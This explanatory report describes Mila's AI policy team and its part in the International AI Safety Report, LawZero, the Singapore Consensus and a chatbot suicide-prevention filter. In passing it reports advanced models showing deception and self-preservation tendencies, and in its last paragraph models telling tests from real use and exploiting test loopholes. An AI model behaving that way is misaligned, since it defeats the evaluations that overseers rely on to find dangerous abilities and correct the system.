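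Most of Mila's published advice to the federal government is on narrower subjects. Mila and the Department of Canadian Heritage brought together AI experts and people from the cultural sector to discuss the use of cultural works in AI training. Jahn and Vilandré wrote the resulting report with Noah Oder. Mila and Canada's two other national AI institutes also studied AI adoption by small and medium-sized companies for a 2025 G7 session, at the federal industry department's request.

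A later paper, written with the British research centre CETaS, covers testing AI before its use in critical infrastructure. It examines when Canada and the United Kingdom could accept each other's test results, much as countries do under aviation safety agreements. It proposes a three-level "traffic-light" system for deciding when a partner's findings can meet domestic requirements. Each government would still make its own decision. The system could avoid duplicate testing, though it would depend on each country trusting the other's evaluators.

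When the government released its national AI strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026, Mila welcomed it without stating any reservations. Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Pisano, who urged the government to act quickly, and scientific director Hugo Larochelle, who praised the expansion of the research chairs programme. It doesn't quote Prud'homme. Mila had a good deal to gain from the strategy, which singled out LawZero as a national champion and expanded a programme that funds many of Mila's professors. Mila's response is therefore better evidence of its interests than of an independent assessment by the policy team.

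## AI safety work after 2023 and the team's part in it

Bengio started most of Mila's AI safety work, and Prud'homme's team clearly contributed to only some of it. Its best-documented contribution is to the International AI Safety Report, where Prud'homme is part of the Secretariat that supports the writers. His connection to Mila's technical safety research is much weaker.

### Bengio's change of view

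After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio came to believe that AI might match human abilities much sooner than he had expected, and that this could bring major risks. According to Mila's 2023–24 impact report, *Rising to the Occasion*, he therefore turned much of his research to alignment and control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, and control means being able to correct or stop the system if it doesn't.

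In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the assessment, which was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments of climate research for governments. Prud'homme's biggest event that winter was the human rights conference, but by May 2024 he was also working on Bengio's report.

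### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The Report covers general-purpose AI, systems that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It summarises research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks, but it doesn't recommend policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second full edition, want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but they may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

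A team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio, writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can influence the text through their nominees but can't veto a finding.

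The UK has a larger role in the Report than other governments. It commissioned the Report, owns the copyright and provides most of the Secretariat through its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

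For the first full edition, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated only the advisory panel, about a third of the 96 experts involved. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) blurs this by referring to 96 experts nominated by those governments and organisations.

The pace of AI development has also added to the work. The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced that a model called o3 had scored much higher than any earlier model on several difficult tests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) therefore includes an added note explaining that its risk assessments predate these results. Later in 2025, the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between the annual editions.

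### Prud'homme's role in the Report

Every edition lists Bengio as chair and Prud'homme as a member of the Secretariat. Other people from Mila have held scientific and writing roles.

| Edition | Mila members of the Secretariat | Other Mila contributors, apart from Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Prud'homme | Sören Mindermann (scientific lead), Danielle Goldfarb (writer) |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Jonathan Barry, Prud'homme | Mindermann (scientific lead), Goldfarb (writer) |
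| First Key Update, October 2025 | Barry, Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse, Cassidy MacNeil, Prud'homme | Shalaleh Rismani (writer) |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | The same five | Rismani (core writer), Mindermann (scientific adviser to the chair) |

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), was the first edition to list five people from Mila in the Secretariat. The second Key Update, from November 2025, lists the same five. Prud'homme is the only one of them who has been in the Secretariat since the interim edition.

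He has therefore been involved since early on, but in a supporting role. The lists don't include him among the writers, scientific advisers or reviewers. They also don't show who did what in the Secretariat, so he may have managed Mila's side of the project or had a smaller part in it. In its profile of him, Mila writes only that he "is involved with" the Report.

The same profile includes the Report and its first Key Update among his publications. The author lists there also include government nominees and British officials from the Secretariat, so they cover everyone who contributed, and his inclusion does not necessarily mean that he helped write either document.

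It is also unclear how much of his team took part. Barry was Bengio's director of policy by September 2025, and the contributor lists identify the other three only with "Mila". *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the Report, lists press contacts at Mila's media team and the British government. The Report therefore drew on at least Bengio's office and Mila's communications staff as well as Prud'homme.

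The Report is probably also why the word "Safety" entered his title in 2024, some months after he joined the Secretariat.

### The British contract

In May 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awarded Mila a £720,000 contract, about C$1.3 million at the time, for the 2025/2026 edition. According to the award notice, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), the contract was to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026, a period that covers both Key Updates and the February 2026 edition. It was a direct award, made without a competition.

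DSIT wanted an organisation with enough technical knowledge to "identify, source and recruit the experts needed to deliver the Report", so Mila's job was more than administrative. The writers have full discretion over the text, and whoever helps to choose them can therefore affect which evidence gets attention and how the Report explains disagreements. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Report and presumably had the final say on the main appointments.

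The notice lists Mila as the supplier and doesn't mention Prud'homme or any department. Still, recruiting and organising contributors is typical secretariat work, and Mila's part of the Secretariat grew from two people to five between January and October 2025. The contract probably paid for some of that growth, and Prud'homme very likely helped manage the work. How much of the money went to his own team is unknown.

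The contract was due to start four months after the first full edition came out, so it can't have funded Mila's work on that edition. The UK supported the edition partly with staff. Eight of the ten people in the Secretariat came from its AI Safety Institute.

### The Singapore conference

Prud'homme, Mila's vice-president, also took part in the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025. The organisers' biography describes him as a specialist in governance and human rights rather than technical safety.

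The participants produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which builds on the January 2025 Report. It divides the research into three areas:

- **Development:** how to build trustworthy systems in the first place.
- **Assessment:** how to measure the risks of a system.
- **Control:** how to monitor a system after its release and intervene if something goes wrong.

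Each layer is meant to catch some of the problems that the others miss. Mila lists the document among Prud'homme's publications, but he had about 80 co-authors, including well-known technical researchers such as Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. His co-authorship shows that he took part in the international discussion on safety research, but it reveals little about his influence on the priorities, most of which depend on expertise in machine learning.

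### Safe AI for Humanity and LawZero

Bengio launched Safe AI for Humanity in June 2024 to look for ways to make AI "safe by design" rather than relying on restrictions added afterwards. Mila presented it as an independent research project with its own team and covered it in the research chapter of its impact report, not the governance chapter. Nothing links Prud'homme's team to the project's research.

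LawZero, the non-profit that succeeded it in June 2025, began at Mila but is a separate organisation. Bengio founded it in response to evidence that the most advanced models were developing dangerous capabilities and tendencies, including deception and self-preservation. Many companies are building agents, AI systems that take actions to pursue goals. LawZero is working on an alternative called Scientist AI, which would be designed to understand the world and answer questions truthfully rather than act, with its reasoning open to inspection. LawZero hopes such a system would be useful for science without having goals that could conflict with people's.

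Mila is LawZero's operating partner, which probably means that it provides services such as administration and office support, though Mila doesn't define the term in its 2024–25 impact report. Mila covers LawZero in that report's chapter on governance and global reach, alongside the AI Policy Fellowship. This is only weak evidence that the policy team helped create LawZero, because the same chapter covers Bengio's international work and LawZero mainly does technical research.

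Bengio's own safety research moved mainly to LawZero. From October 2025, LawZero appears before Mila among his affiliations in the Report's contributor lists. Some staff also moved to LawZero. The clearest case is Justine Gauthier, Mila's former general counsel and head of AI governance.

None of the known members of Prud'homme's policy staff moved to LawZero. Anna Jahn went to McGill, and the others were still representing Mila in January 2026. Mila lost some of its AI governance expertise to LawZero, but apparently from its legal office rather than from Prud'homme's team.

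The money for Bengio's safety and policy work was also largely separate. Mila raised nearly C$2 million in donations to "propel Yoshua Bengio's global leadership", though it lists the sum next to the number of policy fellows, as if both belonged to one programme. Some of the money may have supported projects he shared with Prud'homme, such as the Report, but it would be wrong to count it as the team's budget.

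### The AI Safety Studio

Mila's own applied safety work addresses a more immediate danger. In October 2025 it launched the AI Safety Studio, whose first project aims to protect people in psychological distress, especially young people, when they talk to chatbots. According to ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026), 72% of American teenagers use chatbots, and about one in three uses them for friendship, emotional support or other social purposes. ROOST, a non-profit that develops free online safety tools, argues that general content filters aren't designed for the psychological signals that matter in these conversations.

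In March 2026 Mila held a hackathon on the problem with hundreds of participants from across Canada. It then signed a partnership with ROOST at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. Under the agreement, Mila provides the research, and ROOST helps test the tools and distribute them to companies. The two organisations also plan to work on violent extremism and child sexual exploitation.

They released their first suicide-prevention filter in July 2026 as an open-source beta that developers can use for free. The filter checks a chatbot's replies and flags any that encourage suicide or give instructions for it. The developer's software can then block or change the reply before the user sees it. Simona Gandrabur, who heads the studio, explained the design to La Presse Canadienne in a story published by L'Écho de Laval.

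This tool is narrower than the one Mila and ROOST eventually want, which would also direct young users towards support. A filter that checks replies can stop a chatbot from making a crisis worse, but it may do nothing for a distressed user who gets a harmless, unhelpful answer. It could also block a useful reply, such as a frank one that would have led someone to call a crisis line. Its value will depend on how often it fails in each of these ways in real conversations and on whether chatbot companies use it.

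It isn't clear whom Gandrabur reports to. It may be Frederic Chanay-Savoyen, the vice-president for AI solutions and technology, because Mila covers Gandrabur's studio in its chapter on AI adoption and innovation. But that chapter also covers the AI for Humanity studio, which continues work from Prud'homme's portfolio. The strongest link between Gandrabur's studio and Prud'homme's team is the mental health event that the policy fellowship organised with the studio in January 2026, though working together on an event doesn't show that Prud'homme was in charge of the studio.

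Others have made the public statements about the studio. Gandrabur explained the filter, and Pisano spoke for Mila when it announced the partnership. "AI safety should not be left to a handful of large companies", Pisano said. The studio's cost is also unknown, because Mila's 2024–25 accounts predate it.

### Mila after Bengio's directorship

Bengio announced in March 2025 that he would step down as scientific director and become Mila's scientific adviser, to have more time for safety research and international policy. Laurent Charlin filled in from April until Hugo Larochelle took over in September. Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's, had been running Google's AI research lab in Montreal.

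Some signs suggest that Mila has since shifted its emphasis towards putting AI to use. At the ALL IN conference in September 2025, Larochelle and the McGill professor Joelle Pineau discussed how to turn Canadian research into commercial products faster, while Bengio spoke about the need for safeguards. When the federal government published its AI strategy in June 2026, Larochelle's comment was about research chairs.

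The contrast was sharper a year later. On 16 September 2026 AFP (2026) published an interview with Bengio headlined "We're losing control". The next day, at that year's ALL IN, Mila (2026) and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced new investment in "trustworthy open source AI for everyone". The two messages don't contradict each other, because open code lets outsiders check a system for faults. But the danger Bengio had in mind comes from very capable systems, which nobody can recall once their developers have released them for anyone to download. The 2026 Report treats models released this way as a separate risk-management problem.

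Mila's website in November 2026 listed six strategic research priorities: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and images, and robotics. Safety was not one of them. This is only modest evidence of a change, since Mila could include safety under responsible AI, and readers can learn little from a website heading about what nearly 200 professors study.

Mila nevertheless kept working on safety after Bengio stepped down. The AI Safety Studio opened a month after Larochelle arrived, and Mila stayed in the Report's Secretariat and advertised for a safety researcher in 2026. One of the eight areas of impact that Mila presented at ALL IN in 2025 was "trustworthy models", which it described as making AI systems reliable and safe. Mila and LawZero seem to have divided the work, with LawZero taking on the long-term technical problem of controlling very capable AI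 and Mila keeping the applied projects, the training and its part in the Report.

### Catastrophic risk and human rights

Prud'homme's public work mostly belongs to another tradition, in which an AI system is unsafe if it discriminates, invades people's privacy or leaves them with no way to challenge a decision. Ordinary software can cause these harms, which often fall on people with the least power. Prud'homme sits on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, a Quebec research centre on inequality, and Montreal's legal aid office. Mila summed up the message of his 2024 conference as "the urgent need to integrate human rights in AI governance mechanisms".

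The Report has moved away from these subjects. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, kept one on jobs and added one on human autonomy.

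Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the subjects they left out, noting that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, recognised both frontier risks and effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. They want the Report to complement broader assessments such as that of the UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but Prud'homme's main formal role in safety is now on a document that leaves out much of what his team works on.

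It is even less clear whether environmental harm counts as a safety issue. The 2025 Report treated it as a risk of general-purpose AI, and the policy fellowship held an event about it in January 2026. But Mila presented "sustainable technology" and "trustworthy models" as separate areas at ALL IN, so it apparently didn't consider energy use a safety issue.

Some people at Mila work on both AI ethics and AI safety. Rismani, a core writer of the 2026 Report, and colleagues from Mila and McGill examined nearly 800 measures of AI's ethical effects. They found that most of the measures dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and usually assessed a model or its outputs alone. Few traced how the parts of a larger system might combine to cause harm, a shortcoming that safety engineers would also recognize.

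Both approaches also rely on testing a system before people use it. The equality report that Prud'homme co-led wanted assessments of a system's effects on fundamental rights before its release, and the Report covers tests for dangerous capabilities. To check a hiring system for discrimination, an assessor mainly needs access to its data and results. But Bengio and colleagues warn that it has become more common for the most advanced models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Legal rights to information and redress, the team's strongest subject, don't solve that problem.
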